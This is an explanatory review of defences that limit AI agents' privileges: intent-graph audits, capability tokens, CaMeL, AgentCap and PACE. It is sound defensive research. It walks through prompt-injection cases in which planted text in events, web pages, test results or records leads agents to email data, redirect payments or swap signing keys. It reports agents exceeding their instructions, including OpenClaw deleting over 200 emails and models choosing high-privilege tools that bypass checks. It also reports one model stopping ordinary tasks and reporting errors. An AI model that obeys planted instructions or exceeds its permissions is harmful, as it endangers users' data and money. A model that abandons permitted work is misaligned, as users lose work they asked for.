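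*Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes PAuth, a system that derives an agent's limits from the user's request. A language model translates the request into code, and ordinary software turns that code into exact rules for each tool call. PAuth blocked all 634 attacking calls in its tests. If the code contains a mistake, PAuth will usually block a legitimate call, because it would permit an unrelated call only if the arguments happened to match. But the request has to be specific. "Pay invoice 1043" identifies the supplier and the amount, while "sort out the supplier's account" leaves the agent to decide both.

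Per-step permission, also called just-in-time access, is the narrowest. The agent gets the right to pay immediately before the payment and loses it immediately afterwards, so it holds that right for a few seconds instead of ten minutes. But a person or a program then has to make a decision at every step, and people are not very good at this. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may well have been fine, but a user who almost always clicks "yes" is unlikely to examine the one that should be refused. Software can decide faster, but it needs a way to determine what the task requires.

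### Checking each call against a plan

Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, tests a system that gets this information from a plan. It works as follows:

1. Before the agent reads anything, a language model receives the user's request, the agent's standing instructions and the full list of available tools.
2. The model writes an intent graph, which is a set of steps with the tools each step may use. It restricts an argument only if the request itself fixes the value, such as a named recipient, and it records which steps must come before others.
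3. Each time the agent attempts a tool call, ordinary code checks whether the tool is in the plan, whether the earlier steps are complete and whether the arguments fit. This takes about six millionths of a second.
4. The code blocks a call that uses a tool outside the plan or comes too early, and flags one whose arguments do not fit. It also flags calls that reuse text from a call that recently failed a check.

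In one test, the user asks who else is invited to a networking event and requests their email addresses and a summary. The plan contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description includes a planted instruction to email an attacker, which the undefended agent obeys. The audit allows the two lookups but rejects the email because the plan doesn't include sending mail. The attacker cannot add that step because the model wrote the plan before the event was opened.

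For the main results, Shavit replayed recorded AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and checked which calls the audit would have stopped, rather than running it on a live agent. On the 76 tasks he had kept aside for testing, the list of permitted tools alone reduced the attack success rate from 45.7% to 10.2%. Adding the limits on arguments brought it to 5.5%, and adding the order of steps brought it to 3.3%.

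The plans included about four tools on average, from lists of 11 to 28. At least 15% of ordinary tasks, with no attack, needed a tool that the plan had left out, and the full audit flagged or blocked at least one call in 40% of these tasks. Checking the order of steps caused many of these interruptions and improved security by about two percentage points.

Letting the agent read its user's own mail, files and calendar without a check recovered much of the loss. An injected instruction to read something does little harm until the agent sends or changes something, and the audit still checks those calls. With this exception and no rules on order, the audit blocked 8.8% of ordinary tasks, and 4.3% of attacks reached a harmful step. The audit still had to check web page fetches, because they can also leak data. Shavit also had a second model reconsider the flagged calls without seeing any text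 the tools had returned. In this lighter version of the audit, the second model cleared a quarter of the legitimate calls that had been flagged and none of the 226 harmful ones.

A much simpler defence did nearly as well. In AgentDojo's tool filter, a model reads the request and picks the relevant tools before the agent starts. The filter cut attack success to 6.5%, and the agent completed 69.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 67.1% without a defence. The comparison with the audit is imperfect because the filter was tested in live runs, while the audit used a replay, which cannot show whether an agent would find another route after a refusal. The audit may therefore overstate safety and understate how many tasks a live agent would finish. Still, most of the benefit seems to come from the first of the five levels, hiding tools that the task does not need.

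Shavit then ran a live test with a newer agent, based on GPT-5.2. Without any defence, the agent read the planted instruction in all 20 runs but never followed it, so the audit had nothing to improve. This weakens the case for the audit only slightly. Zero successful attacks in 20 independent runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%, and Shavit used a single, well-known attack. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's results also show that a still newer model, GPT-5.4, can be vulnerable, at least with its reasoning turned off. The audit's 93% is best read as a result about older, more easily fooled agents.

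### How far practice is from the principle

Most agents run with far more access than such a plan would give them. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, scanned the source code of 2,562 applications built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Of these, 1,438 contained code that uses the network, 1,237 contained code that controls processes or other system resources, and 613 contained code that handles files. These counts do not show that the access is excessive, since a tool that fetches web pages has to use the network. More worryingly, they found that MCP servers usually run directly on the user's machine with little or no isolation, so a tool for searching documents could also read the user's passwords and send them elsewhere.

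Some servers do not check who is calling. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 servers that anyone on the internet could contact, and 380 of them did not use OAuth. Some of those 380 had a simpler check, such as a fixed password, but these checks were often weak. In a larger group of 640 servers, the study counted 687 tools that offered to run operating-system commands without requiring credentials.

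Giving software more permissions than it needs is a problem older than AI agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's finding that accounts on cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privilege than they needed. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 applications that run on demand in the cloud. Their developers had granted 538,390 permissions in total, but the applications required only 1,896, or about one in 284. Much of the excess came from wildcards, which are single entries that grant every operation of some kind. The total exaggerates the typical case because one wildcard can add thousands of permissions, and about a quarter of the applications had close to what they needed. Still, developers evidently find it easier to grant everything than to work out which permissions a program needs,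 even when its steps are fixed.

Agents also choose powerful tools when weaker ones would do. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 tasks, each with six tools. Any of the tools could complete the task, but three had more privilege than necessary. To change an employee's manager, for example, an agent could use the normal personnel form or bypass the form's checks by writing directly to the database. The first call to each of the three ordinary tools failed with a temporary error. Six of the eleven models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of the tasks before they had tried all the ordinary ones.

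The errors led GPT-5.2 to use high-privilege tools much more often. It started with one in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. An enforcement point does not prevent these switches if the agent has permission to use all six tools.

### Making privilege a cost

Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege" to address both problems. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and may request more, up to a limit its owner sets. Each extra permission is a lease that expires after a fixed time and has a per-minute price. The agent pays from a budget that refills slowly, and it can return a permission early to spend less. Most importantly, it sees the prices while planning, so it can compare the costs of different ways to do the task. A program outside the model, called the issuer, grants and withdraws permissions.

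The cost per minute is

ρ = s · Σ h · w

The sum runs over the extra permissions the agent holds. The weight w measures how powerful a permission is, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for changing settings or other people's access. The factor h starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps making requests. The multiplier s rises as the agent gets closer to a combination that the organization forbids, such as untrusted input, private data and a way to send data out. If the agent has one of these three, s is 1.5. If it has two, s is 3, and the issuer refuses any request for the third.

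In one worked example, an agent that has been reading public comments has to fix a fault in a public project. The charge for reading the code is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access would give the agent a way to publish data, so the multiplier s rises from 1.5 to 3, and the charge for holding both permissions is 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An agent that requests both at the start and keeps them for 20 minutes uses 240 units. Another agent reads for 6 minutes to find the fault, and only then requests write access. This second request raises the rate for both permissions from 12 to 14 units a minute, and the agent returns them after another 6 minutes. It uses 93 units and has write access for 6 minutes instead of 20.

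They also simulate an attack in which a planted comment tells the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent requests one private repository a minute. Each request uses more of its budget than the last, and the ninth would exceed what remains. The issuer refuses both attempts to publish. The numbers are illustrative. The budget is the weaker of the two protections, because the agent still has access to eight private repositories for at least 11 minutes each, long enough to copy them. Only the rule against the forbidden combination stops the code from getting out. Like any enforcement point, the issuer also fails if the agent can bypass it, for example with a password left inside a tool.

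Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) partly answered the question of whether agents would respond to cost scores in a paper from the same month, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They repeated Yang and colleagues' 544 tasks on eight models, adding a note to each tool such as "Privilege: administer, cost 9/10". The models had no budget and could ignore the notes. The privilege notes reduced premature use of high-privilege tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while notes about response times did not reduce it.

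On most models, however, the notes mainly delayed the use of high-privilege tools. The agent tried all three ordinary tools, got an error from each, and then used a high-privilege one, even though retrying any ordinary tool would have worked. Adding an instruction to prefer low privilege and to retry helped more. Among models that had often misused their tools, the best result with both the notes and the instruction was 51.1% of tasks finished without a high-privilege tool, up from 18.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely took excess privilege even without the notes or the instruction, but it then finished only 19.9% of the tasks because it usually stopped and reported the errors. Prices seem useful as an addition to enforcement, but nobody has yet shown what a real budget would add.

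### Tidying an inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. It had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox, but on the real one it began deleting emails. She tried and failed to stop it from her phone, and it had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached the computer it was running on. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records Yue's explanation that the agent lost her instruction when its software shortened the conversation to save space.

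Least privilege would have prevented this. The assistant needs only permission to read mail to make suggestions, and without a delete tool it cannot delete anything, no matter what it forgets. Least privilege is harder to apply to the request that would normally come next, when the user likes the suggestions and tells the assistant to go ahead and tidy the inbox.

Now the assistant needs the delete tool, so the developer cannot hide it. Checking individual steps helps little because nearly every step is a deletion. An intent graph would include deletion because the user asked for it. Returning less data or limiting sub-agents does not change what the assistant itself may delete. The developer can still restrict the tool's arguments, for example by allowing only newsletters more than a year old, or at most 50 deletions a day. Either limit would reduce the damage, but a rule that picked out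 exactly the unwanted messages would make the agent unnecessary.

Coding agents make the same kind of mistake without any attacker. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a casual request to clean up a folder of five files, two of which were rubbish and one an old backup of passwords and keys. Three of the four agents deleted the backup. The task required giving them permission to delete files in that folder, and they had to guess which ones the user meant.

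The user could first approve a list of messages, and the tool could then delete only those. This makes the assistant's permission precise, but only because a person has already decided which messages to delete. If the assistant decides, it needs permission to make a tool call that could delete either an advertisement or a signed contract, depending only on the message number.

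## Capabilities: attaching authority to each request

When the office assistant deletes a message, it supplies the message number, and the user's account supplies the right to delete. That right applies to any message number, no matter who suggested it. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes how a similar arrangement destroyed a company's billing records and how capabilities would have prevented this.

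### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Hardy's story, which he calls nearly true, took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into code the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and kept them in a file named STAT in its own directory, SYSX, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory.

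SYSX also held the billing records, in a file named BILL. One customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The customer had no right to write to BILL, but the compiler did. The operating system found the compiler's licence valid and opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers several fixes and rejects them all. The compiler could refuse to write in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but no directory had that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some people had legitimate access to it. It could refuse BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and the compiler would need updating whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the output had been correct until Tymshare granted the licence.

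The problem arose because the compiler had rights from two sources and could not specify which to use. It needed its own licence to write statistics, but should have used only the customer's rights to write debugging output. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two sets of rights, but some applications soon needed more than two.

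### Ambient authority and capabilities

A program has ambient authority when it can use its rights on any request merely because of the account it runs under. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, compare this to a door that needs no key and opens automatically for anyone allowed through. Unix file permissions work this way. A program names a file, and the system checks the account's permissions without requiring the program to specify which of its rights it intends to use.

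A capability avoids this by combining a resource's name and the right to use it in one unforgeable token. In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability for STAT, and each customer passes it a capability for the output file. The compiler writes statistics through its own capability and debugging output through the customer's. A customer without a capability for BILL cannot direct debugging output there, because the name alone does not grant access. The compiler no longer needs to inspect file names.

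Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" gives the copying program two file names. The program has to open the files itself, and since the user might name any file, it needs all of the user's file rights. With "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the user's shell opens both files and passes them to the program, which needs access to only those two files. On ordinary systems, however, the program still runs with all the user's rights.

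### How capabilities spread and narrow

A program can hold a capability from the start, get one by creating a resource, receive one from the program that created it, or receive one in a message. The sender of a message must hold both the capability it sends and one for contacting the recipient. Miller and Shapiro summarize these rules as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of capabilities links two groups of programs, neither group can create one.

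A holder can also pass on a weaker version of a capability. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, define a capability as a pair (e, φ), where e is a type of effect, such as writing a file, and φ is a test that the arguments must pass. A capability (e, φ′) is no broader than (e, φ) if

φ′(a) ⇒ φ(a) for all arguments a

so every call that the new capability allows was already allowed. "Send mail to Priya" is narrower than "send mail to anyone in the company". An agent that holds only the company-wide capability can give a sub-agent the one for Priya, but it cannot give it one for an outside address.

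These rules govern permission but not authority, which also includes indirect effects. In Miller and Shapiro's example, a program called Alice has permission to read a password file, but a program called Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file but still lacks the permission.

The capabilities in a system determine which permissions could spread, but the resulting authority also depends on what the programs do. An assessor who looks only at the capabilities has to assume that every program is hostile, and can conclude only that an effect is impossible or that it may be possible. Knowing how some of the programs behave gives a tighter limit on that authority. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later formally defined permission, authority and these limits.

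For example, an agent might send mail only through a small program that removes attachments. From the capabilities alone, an assessor would conclude that the agent might be able to mail a file. Reading the program's code lets the assessor rule out attachments, although the agent could still paste the file's contents into the message. The assessor should keep the worst-case assumption for the language model itself.

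### Confinement and revocation

Critics have long claimed that capability systems cannot confine a program, that is, stop it from passing on its rights or data. W. E. Boebert gave an influential argument for this in 1984. Suppose a system has a secret level and a public level. Secret programs may read public files but not write to them, so that secrets cannot leak. A public program writes its capability for changing a public file into that file. A secret program then reads the file, gets the capability and uses it to write secrets there.

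Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only if capabilities can be passed wherever data can. Most capability systems keep the two separate, so a secret program may have the right to read data from a public file without the right to take capabilities from it. KeyKOS, an operating system that Hardy worked on, did confine programs. One prominent critic acknowledged this in a 1988 thesis, even though he claimed in the same thesis that capability systems could not solve the confinement problem.

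Nobody can take a capability back, as other critics point out, but David Redell had already described a way around this in 1974. Instead of giving Bob a capability for a file, Alice gives him one for a small program that forwards his requests to the file. When Alice switches the program off, Bob still has his capability, but it no longer works for him or for anyone he passed it to.

Forwarders make auditing harder. Miller and Shapiro point out that a security officer who asks which programs have permission to use the file will get a list without Bob on it. Their defence of confinement covers only the channels that a system openly provides, not hidden signals such as the timing of a program's actions.

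Miller and colleagues concede that both criticisms hold if a capability is just a string of bits that works for whoever has a copy, like a physical key. The tokens that agents send over a network are strings of bits, so systems that use them must also check who is presenting each token and whether the issuer has withdrawn it.

### Prompt injection as the same fault

In a prompt injection attack, a web page gives the agent an instruction, and the agent carries it out with the user's rights. The page's author is like Tymshare's customer, who could not write to BILL but could give its name to a program that could. Bouras and colleagues also describe prompt injection as a confused deputy problem.

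*Silent Egress* (2026) points out that the question in Hardy's story is whose rights the compiler should use, whereas for an agent it is what the user wanted. The compiler's code was sound and only needed a way to select the correct authority. An agent that can select among its rights may still choose badly, because planted text can influence the choice. The agent is therefore safer if it doesn't hold the dangerous right while it reads untrusted text.

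Common software for building agents does not tie rights to requests by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All let developers limit which tools an agent can call, but none checks by default whether the particular values in a call are authorized.

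In a test with a simulated merchant account, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a tool call that redirected the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain executed it. Checking the format of the account number would not have stopped the call, because the format was correct. His own checker blocked the same call because the account was not on a list of verified ones. Developers can add such a check themselves, so the result applies only when they have not.

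### Emailing one person

Suppose the user tells the office assistant, "Find the opening hours on the venue's website and email them to Priya." The page contains a hidden instruction to find last month's bank statement in the mailbox and send it to an outside address.

With ambient authority, the assistant is logged in as the user, and its mail tool accepts any address. If the assistant follows the hidden line, it searches the mailbox and calls the mail tool with the attacker's address. The mail server confirms that the user's account may send mail, then sends the statement.

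With capabilities, a program outside the model processes the request before the assistant opens the page. It finds Priya in the user's address book and creates two capabilities, one to fetch the venue's page and one to send a single message to Priya. The mail tool no longer has an address field, so the assistant can supply only a subject and text. If the assistant follows the hidden line, it can't read the mailbox or mail the attacker, because it has no capability for either. It can type the attacker's address into the message, but the message still goes only to Priya.

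An allow-list with only Priya's address would work just as well for this one request, but capabilities help more when there are several. Suppose the user also asks the assistant to email the bank statement to an accountant. If one list covers everything the assistant does, it has to permit reading the mailbox and writing to both people, so the hidden line could get the statement sent to Priya. With capabilities, the software can handle each request in a separate session, and the session that reads the web page never has the right to read the statement.

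If a single session holds all the capabilities, the model can still mix them up. Miller and colleagues similarly warn that a program that tries every key it has until one opens the door can be a confused deputy, even though its keys are separate.

### Separate capabilities for each agent

Bouras and colleagues tested this kind of separation with CapScope, a system for coding agents. Before any agent reads the project's files, a language model proposes the permissions the whole task will need, based on the user's request and the list of file names. Ordinary code checks the proposal and sets it as an upper limit. An orchestrator agent then assigns work to a runner that runs the tests, a patcher that edits the code and a verifier that tests it again. Each gets its own capabilities within the limit.

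In their example, an attacker plants text in the test results telling the agent to replace a signing key with one the attacker knows. Although the edit looks ordinary and the task requires changes to source code, the runner, which is the agent that reads the test results, can't make the edit because it has no capability to write files.

The experiment used five small Python projects, each with one bug, and planted instructions in five kinds of text. Each setting had 75 runs. Attacks succeeded in 47 runs with ambient authority and in 46 with a fixed list of forbidden actions. A policy tailored to the task but shared by all the agents reduced the number to 33, and CapScope's separate capabilities reduced it to 3. The agents completed 72 of 75 repairs with ambient authority and 68 with the shared policy or CapScope. CapScope was slower, averaging 316 seconds per run compared with 145, partly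 because agents kept retrying blocked calls.

The comparison between 33 and 3 is the most informative, because both systems limited the task in advance and differed mainly in whether the agents shared their rights. All three remaining attacks came through a project instruction file that the software loads automatically. CapScope could still fail if a sub-agent received more access than it needed, or if planted text influenced what the orchestrator chose to delegate. Bouras and colleagues used one model and simple bugs, so the exact rates may not carry over to larger projects.

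In CapScope, the model still writes file names, and code outside the model compares them with a table of rights, so CapScope is not a pure capability system. Each agent has its own table, which provides much of the benefit of such a system without requiring developers to redesign the tools.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates planning from reading. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with a plan to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the message "Meeting at 3pm". It works as follows:

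1. A planning model reads the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, and writes a short program. It never sees the chat messages.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the messages.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns Bob's address.
4. The interpreter stores the address with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
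5. Before it sends the message, the interpreter runs a policy for that tool, which checks the tags and allows or refuses the call.

The division between the two models comes from a 2023 design by Simon Willison. The division prevents planted text from adding a step to the plan, but an attacker could still get the quarantined model to return a false address for Bob. The tags and policies are meant to catch this. CaMeL stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", and its designers call the tags capabilities, but the tags are labels on data and do not themselves grant a right to do anything.

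In this example, Nikolaou and colleagues' policy requires a trusted recipient, so it rejects the plan because the address came from the quarantined model, even if the address is correct. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a policy that accepts an untrusted address as long as the subject and body are trusted. An attacker could then redirect the message but not change its subject or body. That risk would be acceptable if the message contained a meeting time, but not if it contained someone's salary.

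CaMeL's planning model also has to write the code that processes each tool's output before any output exists, so it needs the output's format in advance. A plan can include alternatives, such as paying an invoice only if it is overdue, and untrusted text can affect which alternative the program takes but cannot add a new one.

These limits also prevent agents from completing some useful tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that the original system completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the suite's 97 ordinary tasks, with no attacks, and it completed 49. Many of the failures were plans that did not do what the user wanted, and a stronger model would probably produce fewer of them. But in 17 tasks, both CaMeL and the additional checker the researchers were testing blocked the plan for breaking a security rule.

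CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked an orchestrator to send a co-worker a summary of job applicants over Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction to email them to an outside address. The orchestrator then included the summary in its request to a notification agent. Although each agent was running CaMeL correctly, the notification agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted, including the text that came from the records, and added the email to its plan.

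Their solution sends instructions and data through separate channels. The receiving agent's planning model receives the instruction but not the data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that includes text from a tool. They tested this with five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. The average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with the separate channels.

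Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off CaMeL's policies for these tests, so the results measure only how well it protects the plan. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, although they caution that stronger attacks might still work on it.

On another test suite, with 112 professional tasks, CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the reduction was 13.4 points. Separating instructions from data further reduced these two models' task completion by less than one point.

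### AgentCap: a token for every call

CaMeL requires a complete plan before the agent sees any data. AgentCap, by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, lets the agent choose its steps as it goes but requires a new capability for each tool call. The agent proposes a call and states its purpose. A policy engine outside the model then decides whether to issue a signed token, and a gateway checks the token before passing the call to the tool.

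In their banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one transfer. To get it, the agent must already hold a valid token for reading the account balance and must state a purpose that is on a short list. The model writes that purpose itself, so stating it isn't evidence that the model is honest. The check only prevents the agent from using a token for a purpose other than the one it was issued for.

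The policy engine also checks where the payee's account details came from. If a transaction record contains an instruction to send money to an attacker, and the attacker's account appears only in that record, the engine blocks the payment. It allows the payment if the same account also appears in the user's request or another trusted source.

AgentCap's tokens are strings of bits, so a thief could copy one. The gateway checks that a token was issued to the agent presenting it, has not expired and has not been revoked. An agent may delegate to a sub-agent in the same session, but the new token must cover the same action and resource, and it cannot allow more calls or expire later than the original. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and each suspicious event reduces the score by 30%. After two such events the agent loses the right to change anything, and after three it loses all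 its rights.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another prompt injection suite, which has 1,054 attacked cases. They wrote the policies from the tool descriptions and the users' tasks, and fixed them before the tests. The results under attack were:

| Suite and model | Attack success, without → with AgentCap | Task completion, without → with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
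| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% |

When there were no attacks, AgentCap reduced task completion on AgentDojo by 3.1 points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4. The reductions would probably be larger in normal use, because the people who wrote the policies had already read the tasks they needed to allow. A company would have to write its policy before knowing what its employees will ask for.

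The successful attacks against GPT-4o were of three kinds. Some only required the agent to write a particular text, so there was no tool call to block. Others changed an argument that the policy did not protect. The rest planted a value whose source the policy failed to mark as untrusted. A better policy could have stopped the last two kinds, but not the first.

### PACE: checking effects and their origins

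*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) begins with an argument for checking each call as it happens. Agents can install skills, which are packages of instructions and code. Suppose two versions of a mail skill have identical code, but one instructs the model to use a fixed template and the other instructs it to copy a password into the message. A reviewer who checks only the code cannot tell them apart, but a program can detect the difference by inspecting the actual text when the agent tries to send a message.

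PACE makes two checks before each tool call. The first uses a record of where data came from to look for a path from secrets or untrusted text to a dangerous action. If it finds one, it proposes a way to break the path, usually by blocking the call. The second lists the call's effects and compares them with capabilities that PACE derives from the user's request. These capabilities limit the resource, arguments, budget and time allowed, and text written by the model cannot extend them.

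Li and colleagues prove guarantees for a strict version of PACE, in which the final call must satisfy both checks. However, they tested a more permissive version, which can restore a call blocked by the path check if the user's request authorizes the call's effects. The proofs therefore do not fully apply to the tested version.

The evaluation of PACE covers eight test suites and three models. The table gives the AgentDojo results as attack success rates, with task completion rates in brackets. Each model's attack success rate is for the most successful group of attacks, so it is higher than the average over all attacks.

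| Model | No defence | CaMeL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 48.0% (62.6%) | 0.3% (35.1%) | 0% (59.7%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.8% (75.7%) | 28.1% (60.0%) | 5.1% (75.3%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% (73.8%) | 36.1% (57.0%) | 8.1% (72.1%) |

Across all eight suites, PACE had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. Its weakest result in the main comparison was on a harder version of InjecAgent, where 30.8% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna still succeeded, down from 50.5%. The comparison with CaMeL is less certain than the one with no defence, because Li and colleagues ran CaMeL themselves and saw far more attacks succeed than Peters-Gill and colleagues did. The set-up and choice of attacks evidently affect the results a great deal.

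In another test, an automated attacker could revise its attempts on 30 AgentDojo cases where its goal lay outside the user's request. It succeeded in 21 cases without a defence and in none with PACE. With only 30 cases, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as about 11%.

A further experiment with Qwen tested PACE with different parts turned on and off. On the AgentDojo cases tested, the path check alone stopped every attack, but task completion fell from 76.8% to 13.6%. Most useful tasks involve acting on something the agent has read, and the path check treats much of that as dangerous. The effects check alone also stopped every attack and kept completion at 64.6%, compared with 67.2% for the complete system. Comparing a call with what the user requested therefore seems to provide most of PACE's benefit.

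Li and colleagues report that PACE reduces usefulness by at most three points on the full suites. In the smaller experiment, however, completion on one suite, AgentDyn, fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. That experiment used a different mix of tasks, but a company whose work resembled those tasks could lose much more than three points.

### False messages and faulty policies

The assistant's capability to email Priya determines who gets the message, but doesn't ensure that the message is true. If the venue's page gives the wrong opening hours, or says that guests must pay a deposit to a new account, the assistant can pass this on without exceeding its rights. Tallam and Miller raise the same problem with CaMeL, where an instruction hidden in a document can reappear in a summary.

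CaMeL also relies on the user's request being safe. If a user copies a malicious prompt from a stranger's website, the attack goes directly to the planning model.

Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of the policy should come from a model, even indirectly, because whatever corrupts a tool call could also corrupt the rule that checks it. CapScope instead lets a model propose the limits before it has read any untrusted files. This keeps most planted text from influencing the limits, but the model can still make ordinary mistakes. In two of the 75 runs, it left out the permission to edit the code that needed repair.

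People make mistakes in policies too. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao used their analysis tool to find that one of their own policies made it impossible to delete a customer, because the agent needed another permission before it could get the delete permission, and a separate rule prohibited holding both. The code that enforces a policy can also be wrong. An early version of Mellafe Zuvic's checker rejected payments above a ceiling but accepted an amount of "not a number", a special value for undefined results. Checking whether this value is above any ceiling gives "false", so the checker did not treat the payment as too large.

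Even a policy without errors involves a choice about whom to trust. Suppose the office assistant receives an invoice from a new supplier whose bank details appear only in that invoice. If the policy accepts bank details from invoices, a forged invoice can redirect a payment. Otherwise, the assistant cannot pay the supplier until someone confirms the account.

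## What permissions allow in combination

A reviewer who approves an agent's permissions one at a time can judge each one correctly and still approve a dangerous combination. If the office assistant may only read its user's mail, it can see the bank statements but can't send them to anyone. If it may only send mail, it can write to anyone but has no private information to send. An assistant with both permissions can mail a bank statement to a stranger.

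A review of single permissions examines two reachable sets, R({read}) and R({send}). The agent's actual reachable set is R({read, send}), and

R({read}) ∪ R({send}) ⊆ R({read, send})

The set on the right can contain states, such as the leak, that are in neither set on the left.

### Harms that need several permissions at once

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes such cases with rules that have several conditions. One rule might be that reading secrets and sending mail together make a leak possible. The closure of a set of permissions, written cl, is what results from applying every rule whose conditions are all present, and repeating until nothing new appears:

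cl({read}) = {read}

cl({send}) = {send}

cl({read, send}) = {read, send, leak}

A diagram with arrows from single permissions to their results cannot show that a result requires several permissions together. An arrow from "send" to "leak" would make sending mail look dangerous by itself, but leaving it out would hide the leak. Spera also examined 900 recorded runs from two public collections of multi-tool tasks and found such joint requirements in 42.6% of the runs. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure doesn't measure how often joint requirements lead to harm.

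Checking every pair of tools is not enough, because a harm may need three. An agent with 20 tools has 1,140 groups of three and more than a million combinations in all, but a reviewer can check the full set instead of each combination. Adding a permission never removes anything from the closure, which is everything the permissions allow in combination. So if the closure of the full set contains no harm, neither does the closure of any smaller set. The calculation is fast, but the reviewer has to supply the rules, and it will miss harms that depend on a rule or channel the reviewer left out.

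In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how often skills that are safe individually become dangerous together. They collected 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and used a scanner to label what each could do, such as read files or contact the network. They then looked for ten dangerous combinations of these abilities. Of the skills, 651 contained none of the ten on their own, but the scanner found at least one in 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those 651 skills.

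The scanner was crude and reacted even to words in a skill's documentation. After a person reviewed 200 of its findings, Wang and colleagues estimated that only 18.2% of all findings were real risks. That suggests about 4% of the pairs are dangerous, though this estimate needs an extra assumption about pairs with several findings. At that rate, someone who installed ten of these skills at random would have 45 pairs, about two of them dangerous.

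Whether an agent uses a dangerous combination depends on the model. Wang and colleagues directly asked three Claude models to download a program and run it. Haiku 4.5 issued both commands in all nine trials, Opus 4.7 issued only the download in eight, and Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. In a test of six other models, they kept the request the same and changed the installed skills. The models complied in 11 of 18 trials with a dangerous pair installed and in 17 of 18 with no skills. The dangerous pair evidently did not make the models more willing to comply, but it determines how much harm a willing model can do.

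### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together enable many successful attacks on agents: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The attacker puts an instruction in the untrusted content, and the agent follows it by sending the private data to the attacker through the external channel. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents the theft.

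An agent needs very few tools to have private data, untrusted content and a channel for sending data out. A mailbox provides the first two, because anyone can email the user. A tool that loads a web page or an image provides the channel, and so does a link that the user might click. GitHub's MCP server provided all three by itself, and a planted issue could expose a user's private code through it. *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP by Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), lists that attack among those that chain individually harmless tools.

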